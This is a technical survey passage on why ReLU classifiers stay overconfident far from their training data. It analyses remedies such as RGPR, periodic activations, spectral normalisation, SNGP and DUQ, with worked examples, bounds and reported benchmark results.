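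Their small 2025 test on a noisy sine wave shows how hard it is to rank covariances in general. They scored each method by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. When they tuned the prior and the noise level by gradient descent on that score, the full covariance reached 0.51 and the diagonal one 2.58. When they tuned only the prior, by a grid search on the marginal likelihood, the diagonal covariance was the best of the four, at 0.77. They also compared the tangent approximation, which Theorem 2.3 relies on, with sampling weights and running the real network. With the first tuning method, the full covariance scored 0.51 with the tangent approximation and 3.44 with sampling. So an engineer who computes the bound should also check whether the deployed system uses the tangent approximation or sampling.

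### Rescaling the weights

Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $a$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $a$ leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged, but it can change the bound. Suppose both units' hidden weights in the example network are multiplied by 10 and the output weights are divided by 10, with $\Sigma = 0.1\,I$ kept fixed. Where both units are on, $s_{\min}(J)$ rises from 1.54 to 6.18 and the bound falls from 0.963 to 0.69. The averaged predictions also change, because the same noise is now much larger relative to the output weights. A vendor could therefore obtain a low bound by rescaling, but this would also make the averaged predictions less confident everywhere.

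Now suppose the Gaussian is rescaled along with the weights. The hidden weights then have variance 10, the output weights have variance 0.001, and every averaged prediction is unchanged. But $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ falls to 0.001, and Theorem 2.3 gives 0.9997 instead of 0.963. The sharper bound stays at 0.954, because $J\Sigma J^\top$ doesn't change when the weights and their covariance scale together. This invariance is a good reason to prefer the sharper bound even where the two are close.

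Refitting the Laplace approximation after a rescaling causes a further problem, which Pal and Rai (2026) try to fix in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*. The curvature $H$ rescales in the way needed to keep the variance of each prediction unchanged, but the prior term $I/\sigma_0^2$ doesn't. Pal and Rai trained one small network on Fashion-MNIST and made 20 rescaled copies with the same outputs. They then fitted a diagonal Laplace approximation to each copy and chose $\sigma_0^2$ by the marginal likelihood. Between copies, the chosen values differed by a factor of up to 4.1, and the probability of a class on the same image differed by up to 0.26.

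Their remedy is to bring every network to a standard scale before fitting. If a unit's incoming weights and bias have length $s$ and its outgoing weights have length $t$, the method rescales the unit until

$$s^{1-\gamma} = t^{\gamma}$$

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the two lengths become equal. A unit with $s = 8$ and $t = 2$ has its incoming weights halved and its outgoing weights doubled, so both lengths become 4. Rescaling one unit changes the lengths for its neighbours, so the algorithm sweeps through the network until nothing moves. Pal and Rai have no general proof that it converges, though in their experiments it always did within 200 sweeps. The marginal likelihood can select γ as well as $\sigma_0^2$. After this step, the probabilities of the 20 copies agreed to about one part in a million.

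The choice of scale also affects confidence on familiar images. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation gave a mean confidence of 52.6% at an accuracy of 77.4%. Standardising the scale first raised the confidence to 64.3% with almost no change in accuracy, so the network was still underconfident. A Gaussian narrow enough to restore confidence on familiar images may also raise confidence far from the training data, so the limit along each path needs measuring again after the scale is changed.

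The full method does not work on networks with normalisation layers, which break the rescaling symmetry. For these, Pal and Rai standardise only the scale of the last layer. They tested this on CIFAR-100 with residual networks of 18, 50 and 101 layers. The 50-layer network was about 79% accurate, with a mean confidence of 90%. An ordinary last-layer Laplace approximation lowered the mean confidence to 81% on the original network, but to 56% on average on randomly rescaled copies of it. With the standard scale, mean confidence was 81% for every copy. The trained weights were already close to that scale, so the correction made little difference to the original network. Pal and Rai warn that training with a different optimiser or without weight decay could leave a network less well balanced.

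## Making the predictive variance grow faster than the logits

When a ReLU network has a Gaussian distribution over its weights, its confidence levels off above 1/K because the variance of the logit grows only as δ², no faster than the square of the logit's mean. The variance has to grow faster than δ² for the confidence to fall to 1/K.

The infinite-feature method of Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), called ReLU-GP residual (RGPR), makes the predictive variance grow faster by adding a random function to each logit. It leaves the trained network and its Gaussian posterior unchanged. The added function is a Gaussian process with mean zero, whose variance is tiny near the training data and grows as δ³ far away.

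### Where the third power comes from

In a simple example, a single input $x$ feeds infinitely many ReLUs, $\max(0, x - c)$, with kinks at $c = 0, 1, 2$ and so on. Each ReLU has an independent random weight with mean 0 and variance 1. At $x = 3$, three ReLUs are active, with values 3, 2 and 1, so their weighted sum has variance $9 + 4 + 1 = 14$. At $x = 6$ the variance is 91, and at $x = 12$ it is 650. Each doubling of $x$ multiplies the variance by a factor that approaches 8, because every active ReLU grows and more become active.

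If the row stops after three ReLUs, the variance at $x = 12$ is only 365, and each further doubling of $x$ multiplies it by about 4. A finite network behaves the same way, because all its kinks lie within a finite distance along any path.

Kristiadi and colleagues space the kinks ever more closely and shrink the variance of each weight to match. The sum becomes an integral, and the variance at a positive $x$ is

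$$\tau^2 \int_0^x (x - c)^2\, dc = \frac{\tau^2 x^3}{3}$$

where $\tau^2$ sets the overall scale. The covariance between the values at two positive inputs $x \le x'$ is $\tau^2 x^2 (3x' - x)/6$, a formula known as the cubic spline kernel.

The variance's growth rate depends more on how far out the features' kinks extend than on how many features there are, although Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the slower growth to the finite number of features. Infinitely many kinks between 0 and 10 would still give quadratic growth beyond 10.

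So far the variance is zero for every negative input. A mirrored row of ReLUs that point the other way fixes this, and the variance becomes $\tau^2 |x|^3/3$ on both sides. For an input with $n$ coordinates, the method averages over them:

$$\kappa(x, x) = \frac{\tau^2}{3n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|^3$$

Multiplying the one-dimensional kernels instead of averaging them would give zero whenever any coordinate is zero. The input $(100, 0)$ would then get no added variance, however unfamiliar it was. With the average, the added variance grows even if only one coordinate grows, so the method also covers cases like the patient's date in the work of Hoffmann and Klein.

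### Theorem 4 and its assumptions

Theorem 4 of Kristiadi and colleagues states that for any trained ReLU classifier with K classes and a Gaussian posterior, and for every $x \neq 0$, adding this process makes the probability of every class at δx tend to 1/K. It assumes the tangent approximation of the network and the probit formula for several classes, in which the scaled logit of class $k$ is now

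$$\frac{m_k(\delta x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\left(v_k(\delta x) + \delta^3 \kappa(x, x)\right)}}$$

Here $m_k$ and $v_k$ are the mean and variance of the logit for class $k$ under uncertainty in the weights. In the outer region, the numerator grows at most in proportion to δ, while the denominator grows as $\delta^{3/2}$. Every scaled logit therefore goes to zero as δ grows, and the softmax probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K.

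The theorem needs no condition on the slope matrix or the features because the variance comes directly from the input. PreLoad and ProoD, by contrast, fail in directions where all the relevant hidden units switch off. If a two-class network has a constant logit of 4 along some path, its confidence is 0.98 at every distance. Adding a variance of $0.1\,\delta^3$ lowers the confidence to 0.65 at δ = 10 and 0.505 at δ = 100.

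The limit holds without either approximation. In any single draw of the weights, the real network's logits grow at most in proportion to δ, while the standard deviation of the added noise grows as $\delta^{3/2}$. Far enough out, the noise alone determines which class has the largest logit. Because the noise is independent across classes and has the same variance for each, every class has the largest logit in an equal share of the draws.

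With few draws, a system's confidence still can't reach 1/K. In a 2021 test on uniform noise scaled by δ = 2,000, Kristiadi and colleagues used ten draws. For a network trained on house numbers (SVHN), a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation had an average confidence of 63.4%, which RGPR lowered to 27.5%. The ideal is 10%, but when ten draws are each assigned at random to one of ten classes, the most common class gets 27.5% of them on average. The remaining gap is therefore due to the small number of draws, and more draws would shrink it.

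### Adding an untrained process to a trained network

A Gaussian process normally has to be fitted to the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues skip this step by assuming that the data, once centred and scaled, lie so close to the origin that the process is practically zero there. The training labels then carry almost no information about the process, so its posterior is close to its prior.

The error estimate in Lemma 1 is too optimistic. The lemma states that if the squared length of the inputs is at most some small number ρ, the kernel is of order ρ³. The proof takes each coordinate to be at most ρ, but a coordinate can be as large as $\sqrt{\rho}$, so the correct order is $\rho^{3/2}$. For a single coordinate with ρ = 0.01 and τ = 1, the variance can reach 0.0003, a thousand times the value that the proof allows.

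The covariance between a training point and a far-away input isn't negligible either. It is $125\,\tau^2$ between inputs at 0.5 and 1,000, for example. Fitting the process properly would therefore change the predictions far away. But it would reduce the variance by an amount that grows only as δ² and change the mean logit by an amount that grows only as δ, so the limit would still be 1/K.

### How slowly the confidence falls

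Consider a two-class network whose logit has mean $2\delta$ and variance $\delta^2$ along some path, and let the process add a variance of $0.1\,\delta^3$.

| δ | Mean logit | Confidence without the addition | Confidence with the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.845 | 0.842 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.959 | 0.904 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.960 | 0.724 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.961 | 0.579 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.961 | 0.525 |

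With the addition, the confidence first rises to 0.93 near δ = 4, and at δ = 10 it is still higher than at δ = 1. At large δ, the scaled logit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, so the distance must quadruple to halve the gap between the confidence and 0.5. The confidence doesn't come within 0.01 of 0.5 until δ is about 64,000.

Raising $\tau^2$ makes the confidence fall faster as δ grows, but it also lowers the confidence on familiar inputs. If the added variance were $10\,\delta^3$, the confidence would fall to 0.525 by δ = 100, and at δ = 1 it would drop from 0.84 to 0.70.

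Theorem 4 gives no distance at which the confidence falls below a chosen value, but the kernel makes it possible to compute one. For an input of length $r$, the added variance is smallest when all $n$ coordinates are equally large, so it is always at least $\tau^2 r^3/(3n^{3/2})$. Suppose that no logit changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance and that all logits are zero at the origin. Then the size of every scaled logit is at most

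$$\zeta = \frac{L}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{24\, n^{3/2}}{\pi r}}$$

The confidence is at most $\sigma(\zeta)$ with two classes and a single logit, and at most $1/(1 + (K-1)e^{-2\zeta})$ with a softmax over K classes. Under the same two approximations, these bounds hold in every direction, so they rule out high-confidence strips like the one in the first section.

However, for a two-class network with 784 inputs and $L = \tau = 1$, this formula guarantees a confidence below 0.6 only at distances beyond about a million units. Two valid images of that size are at most 28 units apart.

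### The algorithm, with hidden layers

Because the input-space process changes little near the data, Kristiadi and colleagues also place processes on the hidden layers. An image with ordinary pixel values can produce unusual hidden values, which then raise the variance. The prediction for an input $x$ takes five steps:

1. Run the network once with the mean weights, and record the input and the values in each hidden layer.
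2. Standardise every recorded value, using its mean and standard deviation over the training data.
3. Compute κ for the input and for each hidden layer, each with its own $\tau^2$, and add the results to get a variance $v$.
4. Draw weights from the Gaussian posterior, compute the logits, and add independent noise with variance $v$ to each one.
5. Apply the softmax, repeat the fourth step with new draws, and average the probabilities.

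The hidden-layer terms can only add variance, so the limit of 1/K still holds. Beyond ordinary sampling from the posterior, the method requires only one more run of the network and a few sums. The network needs no retraining.

An engineer still has to choose the scales $\tau^2$. Kristiadi and colleagues tuned them using two different objectives. The first maximises the probability of the correct labels on 2,000 held-out familiar images. The second also rewards uniform predictions on noise images, made by shuffling and blurring familiar ones.

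### What the 2021 tests found

The base model was the last-layer Laplace approximation. The table shows FPR95, averaged over several sets of unfamiliar images, and the expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar images.

| Training images | FPR95, base model | FPR95, tuned on familiar images | FPR95, tuned with noise | ECE, base model | ECE, tuned on familiar images | ECE, tuned with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
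| MNIST | 24.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 14.0% | 15.8% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 12.5% |
| SVHN | 15.7% | 13.8% | 9.6% | 12.9% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.5% | 65.8% | 63.0% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 15.8% |

On MNIST, most of the gain came from uniform noise. The base model accepted 99.7% of it, and RGPR accepted none, even when tuned only on familiar digits. Confidence on that noise fell from 95.7% to 15.1%, so RGPR repaired a failure that a last-layer Gaussian alone had left in place. On handwritten letters, FPR95 only fell from 23.3% to 21.7%. (The separate results for the five test sets average slightly higher than the table, at 29.8% before and 4.3% after on MNIST, and 32.9% and 27.2% on CIFAR-10.)

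On CIFAR-10, tuning on familiar images barely helped. Tuning with noise helped most on pictures of clothing, where FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 16.4%. On CIFAR-100 photographs, FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 54.7%, but AUROC worsened from 88.0% to 87.0%.

Tuning on unfamiliar images more than quadrupled the calibration error on CIFAR-10, so Kristiadi and colleagues understate the change there when they describe calibration as slightly worse. Accuracy stayed at 94.3%, but mean confidence on familiar images fell from 93.4% to 85.9%, probably because tuning with noise raised the input's $\tau^2$ from 0.0036 to 47. If every pixel is one standard deviation from its mean, which is not unusual, the process then adds a variance of 16 to each logit. This violates the assumption that the process is negligible at the data.

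On MNIST, the input term is weak. After tuning on familiar digits, every pixel would have to be about 450 standard deviations from its mean before that term added a variance of 1. The last hidden layer's term adds the same variance at 11 standard deviations, so it supplies most of the useful uncertainty. But only the input term is guaranteed to keep growing in every direction. Where the hidden values stop changing, confidence falls towards 1/K only through the input term, and so only at inputs very far from the training data.

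Kristiadi and colleagues also tried tuning with small natural photographs from ImageNet instead of noise images. They write that this improved detection further. It did on SVHN and CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 FPR95 rose to 39.5%, worse than without RGPR, and the calibration error rose to 20.3%.

### Priors that return to a fixed variance

RGPR lets the mean logit grow but adds enough variance to outweigh it. A stationary Gaussian process instead returns the mean to zero far from the data. Its covariance depends only on the difference between two inputs, so its variance before training is the same everywhere. The Gaussian process in the first section is stationary. If its function were a two-class logit, the confidence would fall to 0.505 at 3 units from the known point.

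Ordinary activation functions don't produce stationary covariances. In *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020) designed a family of activations whose covariances are nearly stationary. One is zero for negative $x$ and proportional to $x e^{-\lambda x}$ for positive $x$, so it rises and then decays towards zero. In an infinitely wide hidden layer, the resulting covariance is a stationary covariance multiplied by a Gaussian envelope centred on the origin.

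The envelope makes the variance shrink with distance. With one choice of constants, the variance falls to 5% of its central value at 3 units from the origin, and to six millionths at 6 units. At that distance the logit is almost certainly near zero, which still gives a two-class confidence near one half. But a detector that flags inputs with high variance would treat the farthest inputs as the most familiar.

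Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021), in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, removed the envelope by using periodic activations. Let a hidden unit compute $\sqrt{2}\sin(wx + b)$, with $b$ spread evenly over a full period. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the average product of its values is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[2\sin(wx+b)\sin(wx'+b)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(w(x-x'))\right]$$

because the other term, $\cos(w(x+x')+2b)$, averages to zero over $b$. Only the difference $x - x'$ remains. If $w$ has a standard normal distribution, the result is $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, the covariance in the example above.

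The construction also works approximately with a periodic ReLU, which repeats a piecewise linear pattern forever. Hein and colleagues' theorem does not apply to such a network, because the network has infinitely many linear regions and a path never reaches a final region.

These results concern infinitely wide networks before training, and a finite trained network can behave differently. For example, suppose the logit is $a \sin x$, where $a$ has mean 4 and variance 1. The confidence is 0.97 at $x = \pi/2$ and returns to that value once every period, no matter how large $x$ gets. Uncertainty about the frequency prevents this, because sine waves with different frequencies are out of phase far from the origin and their predictions cancel when averaged. A Gaussian over only the last layer's weights would not prevent it, because the frequencies would stay fixed.

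The uncertainty about the hidden layer is hard to estimate in practice. Meronen and colleagues found that their approximations often misjudged the uncertainty of the bias terms, so they had to use many hidden units. When they rotated handwritten digits, average confidence never fell below about 0.55, even where accuracy was under 20%.

They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ranked images by the variance of the predictions. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the AUROC was 96.1% for ReLU and 98.8% for one periodic network. With CIFAR-100, it was 97.4% for ReLU and 94.2% for the periodic network. The version with the envelope scored 98.7% on house numbers and 97.6% on CIFAR-100, so removing the envelope had no clear benefit on real images.

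*Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) warns that a network trained to imitate a chosen Gaussian process is only guaranteed to match it over the range of inputs used for that training. Farther away, the network can be too confident or too uncertain. The proposed remedy is again to use periodic activations, with their shape adjusted during training.

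### Evidence about the input, or a rule

A reasonable argument for the variance that RGPR adds is that the true function may bend beyond the training data even though the network has no kinks there. A prior that allows further bends at any distance represents this uncertainty, and the training data can do little to remove it.

But the limit of 1/K depends only on this prior. Theorem 4 holds even if Σ is zero, which makes the network a point estimate. In the two-class formula, the method then divides the logit by $\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\kappa(x, x)}$, a temperature that rises with distance from the origin. Any variance that grows faster than δ² would give the same limit. Kristiadi and colleagues prefer the third power because it arises from ReLU features, not because of empirical evidence.

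The regression tests show this. They used ordinary Gaussian processes fitted to four datasets, on house prices, concrete, energy use and wine, with random test inputs scaled by δ = 2,000. Before the kernel was added, the average error bars ranged from 1.0 to 3.1. Afterwards they were 1,974, 1,932, 1,931 and 1,956. With the scale set to $\tau^2 = 0.001$, the kernel alone predicts error bars of about 2,000, regardless of the dataset.

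The hidden-layer terms depend more on what the network has learned, but they treat each feature separately. Suppose two standardised features are always equal in the training data, with values $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$. An input with values $(1, -1)$ is unlike any in the training data but gets the same added variance as the training inputs. An input whose features all equal their averages gets no added variance. Standardising with the full covariance of the features, as Meinke and Hein do for pixels, would increase the variance for $(1, -1)$ but would still add none when every feature equals its average.

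## Keeping distances between inputs in the learned features

RGPR's hidden-layer terms and a Gaussian over the last layer's weights both depend on an input only through its features. When feature collapse gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, no change to the output layer can separate the two. Several methods therefore constrain the earlier layers so that distant inputs have distant features.

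### Why training encourages feature collapse

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) explains feature collapse using a problem with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both have standard normal distributions, and the label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from occasional noise. The most accurate classifier ignores $x_2$, so it can give $(1, 1000)$ the same features as $(1, 0)$, although no training input has an $x_2$ near 1000.

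Whether a detector should flag $(1, 1000)$ depends on what $x_2$ measures. If it is a blood test result, an abnormal value matters even if the test never helped predict the label. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the network should ignore it. The training labels aren't enough to distinguish these cases, and forcing the network to keep $x_2$ can make classification harder.

### Limits on how much distances can change

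A feature map $h$ is bi-Lipschitz if there are two fixed positive numbers $L_1$ and $L_2$ such that, for every pair of inputs,

$$L_1 \|x - x'\| \le \|h(x) - h(x')\| \le L_2 \|x - x'\|$$

The lower limit rules out feature collapse. The upper limit stops tiny changes to the input from producing large changes in the features.

When two inputs $x$ and $x'$ are very close together, $h(x) - h(x')$ is approximately the input Jacobian times $x - x'$. The Jacobian of a bi-Lipschitz map therefore stretches every direction by a factor between $L_1$ and $L_2$, so if it has at least as many rows as columns, all its singular values lie between those limits.

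The converse holds only for the upper limit. If no singular value exceeds $L_2$ anywhere, the features of two inputs are at most $L_2$ times as far apart as the inputs themselves, as adding up the small steps along the straight line between them shows. A lower limit on the singular values doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between features, because the changes in the features along the way can cancel. For example, the map $h(t) = (\cos t, \sin t)$ has a singular value of 1 at every $t$, yet it gives $t = 0$ and $t = 2\pi$ the same features. Measuring the Jacobian at many inputs can therefore reveal local flattening but can't establish that distant inputs stay apart.

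### What a residual block guarantees

Residual networks offer a simple way to obtain both limits. A residual block computes $x + g(x)$, where $g$ is a small network and the $x$ comes from a skip connection. Suppose $g$ has Lipschitz constant $c$ below 1, meaning that $\|g(x) - g(x')\| \le c\|x - x'\|$ for every pair of inputs. The difference between the block's outputs is $(x - x') + (g(x) - g(x'))$. The second part is at most $c$ times as long as the first, so by the triangle inequality the sum has a length between

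$$(1-c)\|x-x'\| \quad \text{and} \quad (1+c)\|x-x'\|$$

The factors multiply across blocks. Eight blocks with $c = 0.5$ can multiply a distance by anything from $0.5^8 \approx 0.004$ to $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$, and one network can reach both extremes. If every block has $g(x) = (-0.5x_1, 0.5x_2)$, a change of 100 in $x_1$ moves the features by 0.39, while a change of 1 in $x_2$ moves them by 25.6. An output layer that measures distances between features would treat the second change as much larger.

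Replacing the input with these features in the earlier radial basis function network weakens its confidence bound. With ten classes, $A = 20$ and γ = 1, the original network gave every class a probability within 0.01 of 1/K beyond a distance of 2.31. With a kernel of $e^{-d^2/2}$ on features that shrink distances by a factor of up to 256, this is guaranteed only beyond a distance of 837, which is far more than 55.4, the largest possible distance between two valid 32 by 32 colour images.

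Keeping the lower factor above 0.5 over eight blocks requires $c \le 0.083$, which severely limits what each block can learn. A trained network may preserve distances much better than its worst case, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

### Spectral normalisation

If $g$ is one layer of weights $W$ followed by a ReLU, its Lipschitz constant is at most the largest singular value of $W$. Spectral normalisation estimates this value at every training step and scales $W$ down whenever the estimate exceeds a chosen limit.

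The estimate comes from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $W$ and then by its transpose, and rescales the result to length one. The matrix from the first section, with rows $(3, 0)$ and $(4, 5)$, stretches $(1, 0)$ by a factor of 5. One round of power iteration turns that vector into $(0.78, 0.62)$, which the matrix stretches by a factor of 6.67, close to the true largest singular value of 6.71.

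The estimate approaches the true value from below, so a poor estimate leaves the weights too large. Scaling this matrix to a limit of 0.95 using the first estimate of 5 would leave its largest singular value at 1.27. Implementations usually keep the vector from one training step to the next, so the estimate improves during training.

Convolutions introduce a larger error if the software flattens the filter into a matrix and normalises that. Suppose a 3 by 3 filter has nine weights of 1/3. Flattened into a single row, the weights have a Euclidean norm of 1, so normalising them to a limit of 1 would leave them unchanged. But when the filter is applied to an evenly grey image, it multiplies every value away from the border by 3.

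Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, base their method on the residual theorem but do not satisfy its conditions. They allow $c = 1$, where the lower factor is zero. For example, $x + \max(0, -x)$ equals $\max(0, x)$, so a block with $c = 1$ can be an ordinary ReLU, which maps every negative number to zero. For their image network they set the limit to 6, because a stricter limit on convolutions reduced accuracy. They acknowledge that this leaves open whether some other mechanism explains the results.

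### Fewer features than pixels

The Wide ResNet used for CIFAR images turns the 3,072 values of each image into 640 features. Its input Jacobian is 640 × 3,072, so at every image there are at least 2,432 independent directions in which the features do not change to first order. Therefore, no training method can make $L_1$ positive.

Large changes to the input can collapse too. Any continuous map from 3,072 pixel values to 640 features gives some image the same features as its photographic negative, in which every value $x_i$ becomes $1 - x_i$. We can choose the image so that at most 640 of its values lie strictly between 0 and 1. At least 2,432 values then flip between 0 and 1, so the two images are at least 49 units apart, close to the maximum of 55.4. Such an image exists by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which states that a continuous map from a sphere in $n + 1$ dimensions to $n$ numbers must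 give some pair of opposite points the same value. The theorem applies because one can map such a sphere, with $n = 640$, continuously into the set of images with at most 640 values strictly between 0 and 1, so that opposite points become negatives of each other.

Neither image needs to resemble the training data, so this argument doesn't prove that any particular familiar image shares its features with an unfamiliar one. Liu and colleagues reply to the general concern by noting that a map can greatly reduce dimension and still nearly preserve distances. Random projections do this for a finite set of points, but only if the points don't depend on the projection, and an attacker can choose an unfamiliar input after studying the network.

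The network's layout also doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. Where a Wide ResNet halves the image's resolution, the skip connection is a convolution, so the block does not compute $x + g(x)$. The last step averages each feature over all positions in the image, which discards the feature's location. Smith and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the published link between these regularisers and distance preservation relies on conditions that do not hold in practice. They offered a weaker explanation for the methods' success, a lower limit that applies to the low-frequency content of images, meaning broad patterns rather than fine detail.

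### SNGP: a Gaussian process on the features

Liu and colleagues call their method the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, or SNGP. It combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process in place of the output layer. The covariance between the logits at two inputs is

$$k(x, x') = e^{-\|h(x)-h(x')\|^2/2}$$

An exact Gaussian process with this covariance returns to its prior as the features of $x$ move away from all the training features. The prior is the same for every class, so the averaged probabilities tend to 1/K.

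An exact Gaussian process is too slow for a large training set, so SNGP approximates it with $D = 1{,}024$ cosine features:

$$\Phi_i(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos(w_i^\top h(x) + b_i)$$

The $w_i$ and $b_i$ are random numbers that stay fixed. The logit of class $k$ is $\beta_k^\top \Phi(x)$, and only the weights $\beta_k$ are trainable in this layer. A Laplace approximation gives a covariance $\Sigma_k$ for them, so the logit has variance $\Phi(x)^\top \Sigma_k \Phi(x)$. To make a prediction, the system draws ten sets of logits from the resulting normal distributions and averages their softmax probabilities.

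### What a finite set of cosines does far away

The product of the features at two inputs, averaged over infinitely many random cosines, equals the covariance above. With 1,024 cosines, the average has a random error of about $1/\sqrt{1024} = 0.03$ when the inputs are far apart. At a feature distance of 5, the exact covariance is 0.000004, so the error is thousands of times larger. The error also doesn't shrink at greater distances, because cosines don't decay.

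Along a straight path in feature space, the logit keeps oscillating, and its average square is $\|\beta_k\|^2/D$ for almost every choice of the random frequencies. In a two-class network with a single logit and $\|\beta\| = 10$, a typical logit far from the training data is 0.31, and the probit approximation gives a confidence of 0.57 if the variance is 1. With $\|\beta\| = 100$, the typical logit is 3.1 and the confidence is 0.93. In the theory, each weight has a standard normal prior, which would discourage such large weights, but Liu and colleagues set the corresponding weight penalty to zero in their experiments.

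The variance doesn't return to 1 either. Its long-run average along the path is the average of the diagonal entries of $\Sigma_k$. If the training data almost completely determine 300 of the 1,024 weight directions and leave the others at their prior, the average variance is 0.71.

In the finite version, confidence therefore does not converge to 1/K, and usually does not converge at all. A sum of finitely many cosines returns arbitrarily close to its earlier values infinitely often. Two cosines with frequencies 1 and 1.4 both repeat exactly after 31.4 units, where the network is as confident as it was at the start. With 1,024 random frequencies, such a return is possible but extremely rare. The chance that 1,024 independent phases all come within 0.1 radians of given values is about $10^{-1533}$.

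We can prove a ceiling like the one for layer normalisation. The vector $\Phi(x)$ has length at most $\sqrt{2}$, so if any two class weight vectors are at most $W$ apart, the gap between any two mean logits is at most $\sqrt{2}\,W$. This ceiling also applies to familiar inputs, so it is usually high.

The published configuration has a further problem, because it applies layer normalisation to the features before computing the cosines. As with layer normalisation before an ordinary output layer, the normalised features usually converge along each path, so the confidence approaches a limit, but that limit need not be low. In a ReLU network without biases, for example, a training image and a copy scaled by a million get the same confidence.

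Liu and colleagues' formal definition of distance awareness doesn't capture the aim either, because it requires uncertainty to rise with the average squared distance to the training inputs. Suppose half of the training inputs lie near −5 and half near 5. The average squared distance is about 25 at zero, in the gap between the two groups, and about 50 at 5, where there are data. The definition would therefore require less uncertainty in the gap than on the data, whereas an ordinary Gaussian process is correctly more uncertain in the gap.

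### SNGP's results

Liu and colleagues trained each method ten times on CIFAR-10. The table gives their 2020 results, including those for versions of SNGP with only one of its two changes. Detection scores are areas under the precision–recall curve (AUPR). Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs in the test.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUPR, house numbers | AUPR, CIFAR-100 |
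|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.0% | 2.3% | 78.1% | 83.5% |
| Spectral normalisation only | 96.0% | 2.5% | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Gaussian process layer only | 95.9% | 2.9% | 97.6% | 88.7% |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 1.8% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 96.6% | 1.0% | 96.4% | 88.8% |

On house numbers, either change alone brought most of the improvement. When the training images were CIFAR-100, however, neither change helped alone. The AUPR on CIFAR-10 images was 74.5% for the ordinary network, 74.5% with spectral normalisation and 74.6% with the Gaussian process layer, but 80.1% with both. This supports combining them, even though the residual theorem can't explain the gain with a limit of 6. SNGP took 6.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 38.1 for the ensemble.

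The detection scores do not measure confidence. Liu and colleagues ranked inputs by

$$\frac{K}{K + \sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

which uses the size of the logits as well as their differences. Ten logits of 0 give a score of 0.5, and ten logits of 5 give 0.007, although the softmax confidence is 0.1 in both cases. A high AUPR here therefore doesn't establish a low confidence.

They also tested SNGP on requests to a chatbot, using the language model BERT. SNGP raised the AUROC for detecting requests outside the chatbot's 150 topics from 89.7% to 96.9%. This result supports SNGP as a detector, but it doesn't test the theorem, because they applied spectral normalisation to only one layer after the pretrained transformer. They judged that the transformer itself already preserved distances well enough.

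### DUQ: distance to a class centre

Deterministic uncertainty quantification, or DUQ, is the method that van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2020. It gives each class a centre $e_c$ and a matrix $W_c$, and scores the class by

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|W_c h(x) - e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of coordinates in the centre and σ sets the width. The system predicts the class with the highest score and treats a low highest score as uncertainty. If the coordinates differ from a centre by a root-mean-square average of 3σ, that class has a score of 0.011. When the transformed features are at least that far from every centre, all the scores are at most 0.011.

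These scores do not add up to one, and a system must not rescale them so that they do. If the nearest centre is 10σ away by this measure and the next nearest is 11σ away, the scores are $e^{-50}$ and $e^{-60.5}$, both near zero, as they should be for an unfamiliar input. Rescaling the two into probabilities would give the nearest class a probability of 0.99997.

In a ReLU network, the scores go to zero along a path if $W_c h(\delta x)$ grows for every class. If the features stop growing, the scores level off, as with PreLoad. The scores can also level off while the features keep growing, if a matrix $W_c$ maps the direction of growth to zero.

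To discourage collapse, DUQ adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\left(\left\|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x)\right\|^2 - 1\right)^2$$

The penalty pushes the length of a single gradient towards 1. At a CIFAR image, this makes the summed score sensitive to changes in one direction and leaves the 3,071 perpendicular directions unconstrained. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say that collapse is still mathematically possible and that their explanation of why the penalty works is speculative.

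The gradient of the summed score can't have the penalty's target length of 1 everywhere. With ten classes, the summed score never exceeds 10, but following a gradient of length 1 for more than 10 units would raise it by more than 10. In particular, the gradient must vanish wherever all the scores approach zero. The penalty can therefore encourage sensitivity near the training data, but not a minimum sensitivity at every distance.

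On a two-dimensional problem with two crescent-shaped classes, DUQ was certain near the data and uncertain elsewhere. It did not show this pattern without the penalty, or with a one-sided penalty that only discouraged gradients longer than 1. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report that DUQ matched or beat ensembles at telling clothing from digits and CIFAR-10 from house numbers. When Liu and colleagues reran DUQ on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 94.7%, and its AUPR was 97.3% for detecting house numbers and 85.4% for detecting CIFAR-100 images.

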